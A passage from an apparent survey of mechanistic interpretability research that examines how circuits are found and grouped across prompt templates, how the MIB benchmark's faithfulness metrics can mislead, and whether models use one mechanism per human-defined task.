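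Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, scaled the approach up to 100,000 tokens in Pythia-70M. They also tried clustering by activations and by estimated effects on the output. For each group, they found a circuit of sparse autoencoder features, giving thousands of circuits in all. In two groups that seemed to have a single mechanism, the circuit showed several. In one of these groups, the model had to predict "to" before a verb. One mechanism detected words that "to" can follow directly, as in "They were excited to". Another detected an object in between, as in "They asked us to". Both affected the output, but they stayed partly separate. So a group can need splitting even when it is based on the model's internals. Marks and colleagues left the evaluation of such groups as an open problem.

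Circuits for hand-written agreement prompts help explain the two groups of templates in GPT-2 small. When a phrase or clause separates the subject from the verb, attention carries the subject's number to the end of the prompt. The circuits for the phrase and clause prompts shared over 85 percent of their features. When the subject comes last, the circuits are simpler and lack this step. This difference fits the suggestion that the groups reflect the position of the noun that controls the verb.

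Later work has kept this aim but changed what it measures. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the discovered quanta often don't match interpretable skills, and that the theory treats skills as independent although some build on others. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) groups tokens by how the model's error on them changed during training. The plain error curves revealed only a simple skill, completing multi-token nouns. Splitting each curve into components revealed a similar skill and several others.

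The largest of these searches is Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*. They describe each token by its susceptibilities, which estimate how each attention head would respond if the token appeared slightly more often in the training data:

$$\chi^{C}_{xy} = -\text{Cov}\big[\phi_C(w),\; \ell_{xy}(w) - L(w)\big]$$

The researchers sample many sets of weights $w$ close to the trained ones. For each set, they record a measurement $\phi_C$ of head $C$, the error $\ell_{xy}$ on token $y$ after context $x$, and the average error $L$ over all text. The covariance shows whether the head's measurement tends to rise or fall with the error on that token.

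In Pythia-14M, 780,000 tokens formed 510 groups that the researchers could interpret. Decimal points and full stops fell into different groups, as did asterisks used for multiplication and for formatting, so the groups reflect more than token identity. Half of the groups matched a sparse autoencoder feature in Pythia-70M, and the groups remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. But one number per head captures little of what the heads pass to one another, so two tokens in the same group could still have different circuits.

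### Grouping parts instead of prompts

A table with a row for each prompt and a column for each part of the model can show which parts each prompt uses. DCD-Cluster groups the rows, while several other projects from 2026 group the columns, combining parts that work together.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) divide the weights of a small language model (67 million parameters, four layers) into simple pieces that add up to the original weights. They train the pieces so that each input needs as few as possible. The model must also keep working when they switch off the pieces an input doesn't need, in any combination, including those that an adversarial search picks to do the most damage. They provide a way to cluster the pieces but rarely use it, because most pieces are interpretable on their own.

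Clustering the rows of such a table could improve on DCD-Cluster, because the adversarial test gives stronger grounds for calling a part unnecessary than a low attribution score does. The pieces also often span several heads, so the groups would not depend on the boundaries between heads. The obstacle is scale, since the method has so far worked on a model about half the size of GPT-2 small.

Grouping rows can also be combined with grouping columns. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) uses Marks and colleagues' method to find circuits for similar behaviours, then looks for features that repeatedly play the same role. For numbered sequences, it found one set of features that recognises an opening bracket and another that recognises repeated context. If two groups of prompts shared a set of features, that would be a reason to consider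 merging the groups.

### How many groups, and where a new prompt belongs

The number of groups is the least settled part of the method. For a dataset of six IOI variants in Qwen, the gap statistic gave 3, 5, 6 or 7 groups, depending on the clustering algorithm and the compression method. For the mixed tasks in GPT-2 small, it gave between 6 and 12. Rai and colleagues also searched only from K = 2 to K = 20, so DCD-Cluster could never put all the prompts in one group. This is a serious limitation in a method for finding out whether a task has one mechanism or several.

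Gordon and colleagues do not choose the number of groups (K) in advance. They link each token to its nearest neighbours and look for sets with low conductance, which here means the share of a set's link weight that leads outside it (the term has a different meaning in CEAP). The search produced 510 groups, though a researcher still has to decide how well separated a group must be.

The simplest way to assign a new prompt to a group would be to score the prompt's edges, compress the scores in the same way, and choose the nearest centre. This rule needs a maximum distance beyond which a prompt belongs to no group, because there is always a nearest centre, even if the model processes the prompt in an entirely new way. EAP-IG also needs a correct answer and a corrupted prompt, so someone has to interpret the new prompt before it can be assigned.

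Another option is to run every group's circuit on the prompt and choose the most faithful one. Rai and colleagues use this "best-of-K" score only to check that their circuits jointly cover the dataset. Choosing the best of several circuits raises the score even when the groups are random, so a high score can't show that the groups are right.

### Describing and checking a group

A group is more useful if someone can say what its prompts have in common. *ADAG* (2026) uses a language model to describe groups of model parts, with one description of the input that activates a group and another of the group's effect on the output. A researcher could similarly describe both the examples in a group of prompts and what the group's circuit does. Describing only the examples risks bringing back the human label that the method was meant to avoid.

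Franco and colleagues test a description of a signal by checking whether it fits the activating passages better than random passages. Researchers could adapt this test to groups of prompts, but they should compare each group with the most similar other group. The description "sentences about giving" would easily separate IOI prompts from random text, but not ABBA prompts from BABA prompts.

A good description still doesn't show that the prompts share a mechanism. In DCD-Cluster, EAP-IG scores determine both the groups and the edges in each group's circuit. If EAP-IG underrates an edge on one template because the gradient is flat there, the template may form its own group, and that group's circuit will lack the edge. Testing faithfulness on held-out prompts helps, but it only tests circuits that the same scores selected. A better check would use a method that wasn't used to form the groups,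 such as direct patching, ACC++ or an intervention.

### A protocol for comparing two templates

No study has yet combined all these checks, but together they suggest a procedure for deciding whether two templates belong to one task in a given model:

1. **Match the prompts.** Use the same names, objects or numbers in both templates, and change one thing at a time. For names and letters in IOI, "Person Mary and Person John" would keep the extra word "Person" and isolate the effect of the letters. Choose the metric and the type of corrupted prompt before looking at any circuits.
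2. **Measure the noise.** Split each template's prompts at random into two halves, find a circuit on each half, and test both circuits on held-out prompts from that template. Repeat this with new splits. If a template's circuits do badly on its own prompts, improve the search before going further.
3. **Cluster the pooled prompts.** Hide the template labels and allow one group as a possible answer. Run the clustering again with a different algorithm, and compare the result with clustering by text alone.
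4. **Exchange the circuits.** Test each template's circuit on the other's held-out prompts. Count a difference as real only if it exceeds the noise from step 2, and count scores that are too high as well as too low.
5. **Exchange an intermediate state.** This is the interchange test, run on prompts that separate the rival mechanisms.
6. **Predict an intervention.** Alter the circuit from one template, after writing down what should happen on new prompts from the other.

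In step 4, suppose the circuits found on template B usually score about 0.90 on B's held-out prompts, and their scores differ by up to 0.05. A circuit from template A that scores 0.87 on those prompts has transferred, but one that scores 0.70 has not.

The exchange tests in steps 4 and 5 should count for more than the clustering. Templates that pass both tests belong in the same group, even if the clustering separates them. Llama's sums of two and three numbers have passed the test in step 4. Templates that fail both tests, with neither circuit transferring, belong in different groups.

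The clustering is most useful when transfer works in only one direction. If prompts from the two templates mix, as Qwen's lists with commas and full stops do, a weak circuit probably explains the one-way transfer, and the next step is to repeat the search with more edges or more prompts. If the prompts separate cleanly, one template may need something extra, which can be looked for in the edges that only its prompts use.

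Researchers could also directly patch just the edges on which two templates differ. This would take far fewer runs than patching every edge, which Rai and colleagues could do only in GPT-2 small because the larger models required too much computing power. It would also check the EAP-IG scores on which the decision depends.

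## How can benchmarks built on human-defined tasks mislead?

A benchmark score measures how well a circuit or method did on one set of prompts, but people usually report it under the name of a task, which covers far more cases than those prompts. Readers can easily take "the circuit is faithful on these 1,000 sentences" to mean "this is how the model identifies indirect objects", which can be false even when the score is correct. For example, the prompts may all have similar wording, or the circuit may combine several mechanisms or leave out one that the model rarely needs.

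### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller and colleagues released MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, in 2025 because researchers had mostly tested new methods with their own measures, which made the methods hard to compare. It has two tracks. In the circuit localisation track, a method ranks a model's edges or other parts, and the benchmark tests circuits built from that ranking. In the causal variable track, people specify an intermediate quantity, such as the digit carried in a sum, and the method must find where the model stores it. The benchmark uses GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

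| Task | What the model has to do | Range of wordings |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | Name the person who receives something | 43 templates |
| Arithmetic | Add or subtract two numbers of up to two digits | Six templates, four in words and two in digits |
| Multiple choice | Pick the colour that the question itself states | 260 questions in one format |
| ARC | Answer a school science question | About 7,500 questions in one format |

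The causal variable track also has prompts about the country, continent and language of various cities.

The IOI part tests circuits on new wordings. Mueller and colleagues divided the templates, names, places and objects into four separate groups, so none of the templates used to find a circuit appear in the test. They don't describe a similar division of the six arithmetic templates, so a high arithmetic score may show only that a circuit works for the phrasings used to find it.

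The two multiple-choice tasks vary least in format. Their standard questions label the four options A to D, and versions with other labels serve only as corrupted prompts. Mueller and colleagues also measured how well the models answer these other versions. On the easier ARC questions, Qwen2.5-0.5B got 73 percent right with the usual letters but only 26 percent, about chance, with random letters. A circuit found on the A-to-D version therefore can't explain how Qwen answers science questions in general.

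MIB has public leaderboards that score new submissions on private test prompts.

### What a high circuit score establishes

In the circuit track, MIB tests circuits of ten sizes from each ranking. Two measures summarise the curve of their faithfulness $f$ against $k$, the share of the model's edges that a circuit contains:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

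CPR, the circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CMD, the circuit–model distance, is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best. Circuits that matched the full model at every size would have a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0.

For IOI, EAP-IG has a CMD of 0.01 to 0.04 in the four models, compared with about 0.7 for random rankings. This is good evidence that EAP-IG finds edges that affect the model's preference for the right name, including on templates it was not run on.

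But a high CPR does not show that a circuit resembles the model. On IOI in Gemma-2 2B, EAP-IG has a CPR of 3.20, so on average its circuits prefer the right name about three times as strongly as the full model does. Mueller and colleagues intend CPR for finding components that help with a task, and CMD for explaining the whole algorithm, including the parts that work against the right answer. Anyone who uses CPR to judge how well a circuit explains the model will favour circuits that omit those parts.

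A task's name can also overstate what its score measures. Llama-3.1-8B gave the right name on 71 percent of the IOI prompts when it could produce any token, and on all of them when it only had to rank the possible names. Faithfulness depends on a difference between logits, which is closer to the ranking test. So even a circuit with a perfect score would explain why Llama ranks "Mary" above "John", but not why it often produces some other token.

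CMD also gives little weight to small circuits, because its size axis runs evenly from 0 to 100 percent of the edges, and circuits with less than 5 percent of the edges cover only a twentieth of it. Suppose a method's circuits recover nothing at sizes up to 2 percent and match the model perfectly from 5 percent upwards. Its CMD would be about 0.034, close to EAP-IG's 0.03 for IOI in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG probably does better than that at small sizes, but CMD alone doesn't show it.

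Chen and colleagues object that MIB rewards circuits for doing well with as few components as possible, and so relies on the assumption that compression will lead to a single essential core. Their two IOI subgraphs with almost no edges in common suggest that there may be no such core. But MIB rewards small size only slightly, and neither CPR nor CMD compares a circuit with a reference, so two circuits with completely different edges can get the same score. Mueller and colleagues also say that their treatment of size is useful mainly for comparing methods. These points weaken the objection, but it is fair against readers who take the top-scoring circuit to be *the* mechanism.

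It applies more directly to an extra test in MIB, which uses a model trained to contain a known IOI circuit. The test measures how well a method's ranking separates the known edges from the others, so a method that found a different but equally faithful circuit would score lower. That may be fair, because the researchers know which circuit they trained the model to use. Direct patching had the best CMD of any method for IOI in GPT-2 small, at 0.02, but it scored only 0.28 on the known circuit, where a random ranking should score about 0.5. The models differ, and Mueller and colleagues used fewer prompts for this slow method. Still, the result suggests that a method with a good faithfulness score in one model may not find the right edges in another.

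### An algorithm the model may not use

The causal variable track starts from an algorithm that people wrote, and the model may not follow it. For addition, the algorithm adds the ones digits and carries a 1 to the tens if necessary. To check whether a model does the same, a researcher can run it on 17 + 25, which needs a carry, and 30 + 47, which doesn't. The researcher then copies the part of the model's state that supposedly stores the carry from the second sum into the first. If that part does store the carry, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the share of such swaps that give the predicted answer.

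None of the methods Mueller and colleagues tried reliably found the carry in addition. The best score was 65 percent in Llama-3.1-8B and 44 percent in Gemma-2 2B, and they describe the Gemma results as no better than chance. The method that scored 65 percent for the carry in Llama scored 91 percent for a different variable, the position of the right option in a multiple-choice list. So the low score for the carry is probably not just a failure of the method.

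Mueller and colleagues accept that these models may have no carry variable. That would fit the narrow rules of thumb that Nikankin and colleagues found in the arithmetic neurons of Llama3-8B. The models may instead store the carry in a form that simple linear methods can't detect. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports that methods using non-linear functions substantially improved results on this track. But a more flexible function may also find a match for a variable that the model doesn't use. A higher score would be better evidence for the human algorithm if the same function failed on algorithms that researchers know to be wrong.

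### A good score for a mixture

High faithfulness can't show that a circuit represents a single mechanism either. For example, Rai and colleagues found a highly faithful circuit using prompts that were half addition and half entity binding. For each circuit in the table, they ran EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 600 prompts and kept the top 5 percent of edges.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on entity binding |
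|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Someone who saw only the last row could easily conclude that Llama uses one mechanism for both.

All three circuits are the same size. The mixed one contains 83 percent of the entity-binding circuit's edges but only 43 percent of the arithmetic circuit's, yet it matches the arithmetic circuit's score. Many of the arithmetic circuit's edges were therefore not needed for that score, so a limit of 5 percent left room for a second mechanism. A tighter limit might have exposed the mixture, because the circuit might not have had enough edges for both tasks.

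The same thing happened with other tasks and models. Across ten pairs of tasks in three models, no circuit from an even mixture scored below 0.46 on either task. But it doesn't happen with every method. When Rai and colleagues used plain EAP on arithmetic and entity binding, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on arithmetic and only 0.08 on entity binding. They conclude that a search can combine mechanisms without this showing in the faithfulness score, though this won't happen with every mixture.

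The experiment shows that a good score can't rule out a mixture of tasks that the model processes differently. Sums and lists of boxes are obviously different tasks, so the result doesn't establish that ordinary benchmarks contain such mixtures. But if a model processed two IOI templates as differently as it processes these two tasks, a benchmark that pooled the templates could give an equally good score.

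### Rare mechanisms lost in the average

In an even mixture, both mechanisms have enough weight to get into the circuit. A mechanism that matters on only a few prompts can be left out. Suppose one edge is vital on 5 percent of the prompts, scoring 1 on those and 0 on the rest, while another edge scores 0.1 on every prompt. Their averages are 0.05 and 0.1, so the weaker edge ranks higher. If the circuit has room for only one of them, the search discards the vital edge. It would rank higher only if it were vital on more than 10 percent of the prompts.

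The loss would barely lower the faithfulness score. If the circuit matches the model perfectly on 95 prompts out of 100 and recovers nothing on the other five, its average faithfulness is 0.95. A circuit that fails completely on a fifth of the prompts could still reach the usual target of 0.80 if it matches the model perfectly on the rest.

The failure can be even harder to see if the model's preference is weak on the rare prompts. Wu and colleagues distinguish two ways to calculate faithfulness for a whole dataset:

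$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{Q^C_i}{Q^G_i} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{\sum_i Q^C_i}{\sum_i Q^G_i}$$

Here $Q^G_i$ is the change in the full model's metric between the corrupted and the clean version of prompt $i$, and $Q^C_i$ is the same change for the circuit. In the example, suppose the full model's change is 4 on each of the 95 common prompts and 1 on each of the five rare ones. The first formula still gives 0.95, but the second gives 380 / 385, or 0.99. Wu and colleagues recommend the second, because a few prompts with tiny changes can dominate the first. The second formula is a sensible protection against noise, but it also hides failures on any template where the model has only a slight preference.

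Rai and colleagues provide some evidence on how common a mechanism must be for averaging over prompts to recover it. They varied the proportions of IOI and sequence-completion prompts in GPT-2 small in steps of 10 percentage points. When 30 percent of the prompts were IOI, the mixed circuit was 88 percent as faithful on IOI as the dedicated IOI circuit, and at 40 percent it was equally faithful. Neither task made up less than 10 percent of a mixture, so they did not test the rarer cases in which a vital edge is most likely to drop out. They warn that averaging may only partly recover mechanisms that few examples use.

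### From a circuit to an intervention

Researchers sometimes go further and claim that changing a circuit will change how the model performs the task. Wu and colleagues doubt this, because users can phrase a task in countless ways and an intervention that works in experiments may not work for new wordings.

Their example is the failed intervention on two agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The table gives the probability of the correct verb forms minus the probability of the incorrect ones.

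| Prompt | Full model | Prompt's own circuit | Other prompt's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The senators like to watch television shows and | 0.353 | 0.336 | 0.257 |
| The teachers the parent | 0.120 | 0.072 | −0.224 |

On the second prompt, the borrowed circuit reverses the preference. Wu and colleagues say they meant to encourage plural verbs, but in their list of templates "The teachers the parent" takes a singular verb, so the direction may be the other way round. The sign changes in either case.

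Whether the borrowed circuit pushed the model the wrong way is less clear. In this test, everything outside the circuit keeps its value from the corrupted prompt, "The teachers the parents", which calls for the opposite verb form, so a circuit with no effect would probably get a negative score too. Wu and colleagues do not give the score for the corrupted prompt, so the circuit may have done nothing. This would make sense, because the clean and corrupted prompts differ only in their last noun, while the circuit from the senators prompt has to carry information from a noun near the beginning.

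The exchange worked fairly well in the other direction, and this is only one of many possible pairs. The result shows that an intervention can fail badly on a new template, but not how often that happens.

Some evidence points the other way. Zheng and Shi used a single set of heads to correct errors across 19 relations. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that interventions on circuits have improved benchmark results, and that some researchers who edit facts in models have tested paraphrases, although this is not yet standard practice. Interventions on untested wordings are unreliable in that nobody can be sure beforehand that they will work, but most of them may work.

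Researchers can estimate the failure rate by sampling templates. Suppose an intervention works on all 30 of 30 new templates. If it failed on 10 percent of all templates, there would be only a 4 percent chance of seeing 30 successes, so the true failure rate is probably lower. Adding more prompts from the same templates would not help much, since 10,000 prompts from 15 templates still test only 15 wordings. The calculation also assumes a random sample, but people who write test templates may not phrase things the way users do.

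### Checks and what they cost

Holding back some templates for testing, as MIB does for IOI, guards against claims that depend on one phrasing. This requires writing enough templates, and those reserved for testing can't be used in the search.

Reporting results for each template takes almost no extra compute, because the model runs are the same, but the separate scores are noisier. MIB divides its 43 IOI templates into four groups of about 11, so a test set of 1,000 prompts has fewer than 100 for each template. Rai and colleagues measured a median noise floor of 0.056 with 200 prompts, and with 100 it would be roughly 0.08. Scores with that much noise can still reveal a large failure, such as a score of 0.27 where another circuit scores 0.93.

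But separate scores would not have exposed the mixture of arithmetic and entity binding, because the mixed circuit did well on both. To detect such a mixture, researchers have to find a circuit for each template and test it on all the others. This takes 15 searches and 210 cross-tests with 15 templates, and 1,806 cross-tests with 43. Rai and colleagues kept the number down by comparing only variants that differ in one respect. The test also only detects differences between groups of prompts that researchers have already separated.

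Méloux and colleagues want researchers to bootstrap routinely and report how stable their circuits are. They used 100 redrawn datasets, but with EAP-IG this need not take 100 times the computation, because researchers can compute each prompt's edge scores once, store them, and average them again for each redraw. For 1,000 prompts in GPT-2 small, this requires storing about 32 million numbers. Researchers still need to run the model again to test the resulting circuits.

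Resampling individual prompts can't reveal that a dataset mixes tasks, because a dataset that is half arithmetic will still be about half arithmetic. Resampling whole templates would be more informative. With 15 templates, each resample leaves out about five, which can serve as held-out tests. If the circuit changes much more when researchers resample templates than when they resample individual prompts, it depends on the wording.

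Researchers can also limit their claims to the prompts they tested, which takes no computation. They would write that a circuit with 5 percent of the edges in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has a faithfulness of 0.92 on sums of two numbers written in digits, rather than call it "the addition circuit". Wu and colleagues similarly ask researchers to test any statement about a task circuit with other templates, and warn that benchmarks that ignore templates can be inconclusive. But narrow claims are harder to combine, because two studies of addition that use different prompts may no longer be about the same thing.

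## Why keep human-defined tasks, and can models be trained to fit them?

The best reason to keep human-defined tasks is that people judge models by them. Someone who asks for the opposite of "push" wants the right word however they phrase the request. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that how such requests are posed can change Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by a factor of four. That variation is a fault only if the prompts all pose the same task. If every group of prompts with its own circuit is a separate task, the model is just better at some tasks than others.

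Even the claim that GPT-2 small solves IOI in two ways relies on a human definition of the task, because we can't tell from the circuits that both solve the same problem. If a task is defined as the set of prompts that engage one circuit, no model can use two circuits for one task. Wu and colleagues therefore need the human definition to describe the redundancy they object to.

People also choose which behaviours to study for human reasons. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) suggest deception and refusal as narrow areas worth explaining first. A model might deceive people through several circuits, so an account of only one would be incomplete. To notice this, researchers need an idea of deception that doesn't depend on that circuit.

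These arguments support using human-defined tasks to judge models, but only evidence about a model can show whether anything inside it corresponds to such a task.

### Heads that name the task

Yang and colleagues compared two ways of posing a task. An instruction prompt describes it, as in "The capital city of Japan is", while an example prompt demonstrates it, as in "Korea: Seoul; Japan:". They looked for attention heads whose output describes the task in words, which they call lexical task heads, in four steps:

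1. They listed words that describe each task, such as "city" and "capital" for naming capitals, or "opposite" and "reverse" for antonyms.
2. They took each head's output at the end of a prompt and converted it directly into scores for the words in the vocabulary, a technique known as the logit lens.
3. They counted a head for that prompt if at least one of its ten highest-scoring tokens was on the list.
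4. They counted it for a prompting style if it passed on at least 10 percent of the prompts in that style. For the comparison between styles, they used only prompts that the model answered correctly.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, head 25 in layer 16 gives words like "cities" for both kinds of capital-city prompt, and words like "companies" when the task is to name a product's maker. On average across 17 tasks, the two prompting styles shared 73 percent of a task's lexical task heads.

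This figure covers only heads that pass the word test, so it doesn't mean that the styles share 73 percent of a circuit. The test is lenient, since a head can qualify even if it produces a task word on only one prompt in ten. Because people wrote the word lists, the search can't find a representation of the task that has no name. The choice of words seems to matter less, since lists written by three language models led to comparable heads.

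Patching gives better evidence that the heads do the same job in both styles. The researchers averaged the heads' outputs over many prompts, so that no particular answer would dominate, and inserted scaled-up averages into bare prompts such as "Japan:". Accuracy rose by similar amounts whichever style or wording the averages came from. Averages from a related task, naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect in the same heads, so the heads seem to carry a signal for the task itself. But they accounted for 10 to 90 percent of performance, depending on the task, so other parts of the model must often matter too.

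### Why some prompts work better than others

The same heads help explain why accuracy varies. Prompts that led to correct answers activated more of the shared heads, and more strongly. As prompts included more examples, the number of active heads or the strength of their output rose along with accuracy in 14 of the 17 tasks.

This could be a side effect of clearer prompts, so Yang and colleagues also took prompts that the model had got wrong and replaced the heads' outputs with scaled-up averages from successful prompts. This corrected some of the answers and led more of the model's "retrieval heads", which output the answer itself, to produce the right one. Plausibly, the lexical task heads specify what to look up and the retrieval heads look it up.

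Ambiguous prompts can activate the heads for a competing task. Given "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the model should name the car's maker, Dodge. But North Korea is both the maker of the Hwasong-6 missile and its country, and the model answered "America". On ambiguous prompts, the heads for naming a maker were less active than usual and the heads for naming a country were more active.

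In a second experiment, the model had to pick the even number from a list. It was right 94 percent of the time when the examples made the rule clear, and never when the even number was also the first number in every example. Those wrong answers are hard to call a failure, because "pick the first number" fits the examples equally well. A human-defined task is a fair standard only when the prompt gives enough information to identify it.

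### A different result from different heads

In an earlier study, *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) found much less in common between instructions and examples. They studied function vectors, which are sums of the average outputs of a few attention heads. Adding such a vector to the residual stream can make a model perform a task that the prompt doesn't mention.

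They chose the heads using uninformative prompts, such as examples with shuffled answers. They replaced one head's output with its average on proper prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. The 20 heads with the largest effects for instructions and the 20 for examples had seven heads in common in Llama-3.2-3B and only four in Llama-3.1-8B. Two random sets of 20 from the larger model's 1,024 heads would usually share none or one, so the overlap is small but unlikely to be chance.

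The two studies used many of the same tasks and closely related models, but they selected different heads. Davidson and colleagues chose heads by their effect on the answer, while Yang and colleagues chose them by the words in their output. Yang and colleagues compared the two kinds of head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that they were largely separate. So the model appears to have one kind of task representation that both styles mostly share and another that mostly differs between them.

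Switching from examples to instructions is also a bigger change than rephrasing an instruction. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests rephrasing in two other models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, which rated sentences on a scale. It reports that rewording the rating instruction changed the circuit about as much as resampling the data did. In one case, the circuits for the two wordings had an edge overlap of 75 percent, compared with 65 to 70 percent for circuits from two halves of the same data. Overlap was lower in some cases where the labels in the prompt also changed.

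*Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) gives similar evidence for Llama3-8B-Instruct. The paper models how a question about the emotion in a story changes the LLM's internal states. In most layers, a model of this change fitted to one phrasing of the question also worked for another. These results make it less likely that every new wording produces a new mechanism, although each covers only a few paraphrases.

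### One task at one level, several at another

Both notions of a task can be partly right because they may describe different levels of the same model. For example, in the multilingual version of IOI that Franco and colleagues ran, mGPT's circuits share many components across languages but often differ in their signals, so the human category fits the components well but the signals less well.

But even the signals are not entirely language-specific. The circuits grouped first by name order and then by language, so an English ABBA circuit tends to be closer to a Portuguese ABBA circuit than to an English BABA one. To a person, the problem stays the same whether the sentence is translated or the two names are swapped, but translation changed the circuit less, even though it changes far more of the text.

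A model could also have a common representation of what to do and several ways of doing it. The lexical task heads would then be the common representation, and the template-dependent circuits would be the different ways of doing the task. However, Yang and colleagues studied tasks that a word or two can describe, and didn't include IOI or subject–verb agreement. A sentence about Mary and John contains no instruction to find the indirect object, so it may not activate anything like a lexical task head.

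For now, it makes sense to use the human-defined task to state the question and the model-centred one to state the answer. For example, "GPT-2 small handles IOI with two main groups of circuits" would mean little without both the human-defined task, IOI, and the model-centred description in terms of circuit groups.

### Is a model with several algorithms less intelligent?

Wu and colleagues argue that models should fit human-defined tasks more closely. They start from an old idea in AI, that intelligence is the ability to find short descriptions of data that still predict it accurately. The idea draws on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. If a person can solve every prompt in a task with one algorithm, a model should need only one circuit. A model that uses a separate algorithm for each template stores more than it needs, so on this view it is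 less intelligent than it could be.

The weak point is that a short description is only half of compression. A common way to measure the whole is

$$L(M) + L(D \mid M),$$

where $L(M)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the model and $L(D \mid M)$ is the number needed to encode the data with the model's help. Better predictions make the second term smaller. Suppose a special routine for one template takes 10,000 bits to describe and saves 0.01 bits on each of 10 million prompts. It adds 10,000 bits to the first term but removes 100,000 from the second, so the model with the extra routine compresses the data better. Separate algorithms are wasteful only if they predict no better than a general one would, or not enough better to justify their length.

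Counting circuits is also a poor measure of a description's length, because circuits with different edges may carry out the same computation, as the copying experiments with common and rare words suggest.

The argument is more convincing for unfamiliar wordings. The number of possible templates is unlimited, so a model can't have a special routine for each. If separate routines are a weakness, models with more similar circuits across templates should lose less accuracy on new templates. Researchers could test this by comparing models that are equally accurate on familiar wordings.

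Redundancy might also make a model more robust, but only if several routes work on the same prompt. If three independent routes are each right 90 percent of the time, a majority vote is right 97 percent of the time. Routes within one model are unlikely to be fully independent, but GPT-2 small has some redundancy of this kind on IOI, where other heads compensate for disabled name movers. Davidson and colleagues found that adding the instruction and example vectors together usually worked better than adding either alone. In some models, though, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the benefit came from a stronger intervention. A model that uses one algorithm for template A and another for template B doesn't get this protection, because only one runs on any given prompt.

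On the other hand, a single compact algorithm can be fragile. Gao and colleagues found one that a small model uses to close nested lists in Python. It detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the preceding text, which gives a rough measure of how deeply the list is nested. But the average falls as the list gets longer, so two brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but 0.02 over 100. As a result, the model closes long nested lists incorrectly, and ordinary models of similar ability make the same mistake. A second way of counting brackets would be redundant on short lists but might help on long ones.

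### What happened in sparse models

The bracket circuit comes from an attempt to make models easier to interpret by giving them very few connections. Gao and colleagues trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Across 20 simple coding tasks, the circuits in a sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than in an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well. However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense models of similar ability.

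Wu and colleagues wondered whether the circuits shrink because the model has too few weights and must merge its circuits for different templates. They tested the published models on two tasks with 16 templates each. In the first, the model closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the second, it must predict a colon and a new line after "else" but not after "elif". They ran CEAP on individual prompts, kept about 5.2 percent of the edges, and averaged the overlap between circuits from different templates.

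| Model | Nonzero weights | Overlap between templates, quotation marks | Overlap between templates, else/elif |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0.9 million | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Sparse | 3.7 million | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Sparse | 14.8 million | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Dense | Nearly all | 0.37 | 0.39 |

The fairest comparison is between the dense model and the sparse model with 3.7 million nonzero weights, because they predict code about equally well. The sparse model has less overlap on quotation marks and the same overlap on else/elif, so there is no sign that sparsity merged the circuits. Limiting how many activations can be nonzero lowered the overlap further. At a limit of about 6 percent, the overlap on quotation marks in the 3.7-million model fell to 0.21.

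These numbers may exaggerate the differences between templates. Random selections of 5.2 percent of the edges would overlap by only about 0.03, so the circuits have a lot in common. The circuits also reproduce the full model's behaviour almost perfectly, which suggests that smaller ones might have been enough. In the else/elif task, the model only has to use the last word. If most of the selected edges are unnecessary for that, differences among them are weak evidence about the algorithm.

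Among the sparse models, overlap rises as the number of weights falls, both between templates for the same task and between the two tasks. Overlap between the tasks reaches a level comparable with that between quotation-mark templates, so the rise within a task does not by itself indicate merging.

The rise has two possible explanations. The model may have replaced several routines with one general routine, which would support the compression argument. Or it may have kept its separate routines and built them from a smaller stock of parts. Suppose two circuits each use 100 edges chosen at random from 1,000. They will share about 10, an overlap of 0.05. If only 500 edges are available, they will share about 20, and the overlap will double to 0.11 even though no routines have merged.

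General sharing of parts more easily explains the rise in overlap between tasks, but some merging within each task is still possible. Subtracting one overlap from the other wouldn't show whether this merging occurred, because both tasks involve Python punctuation and may share some steps.

Comparing connections at a finer level might help. Wu and colleagues compared those between whole heads and MLP blocks, whereas Gao and colleagues traced single neurons and channels. At that level, the four main parts of one quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model. The circuit uses only nine of them, so the same parts could serve other purposes through the remaining connections.

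Researchers could also examine the weights that two templates share. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that many single weights in these models have an understandable function, but warns that a weight can contribute differently to different circuits. If the shared weights did the same thing on both templates, that would favour merging the templates. Otherwise, the model would merely be reusing parts.

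### Training for a common mechanism

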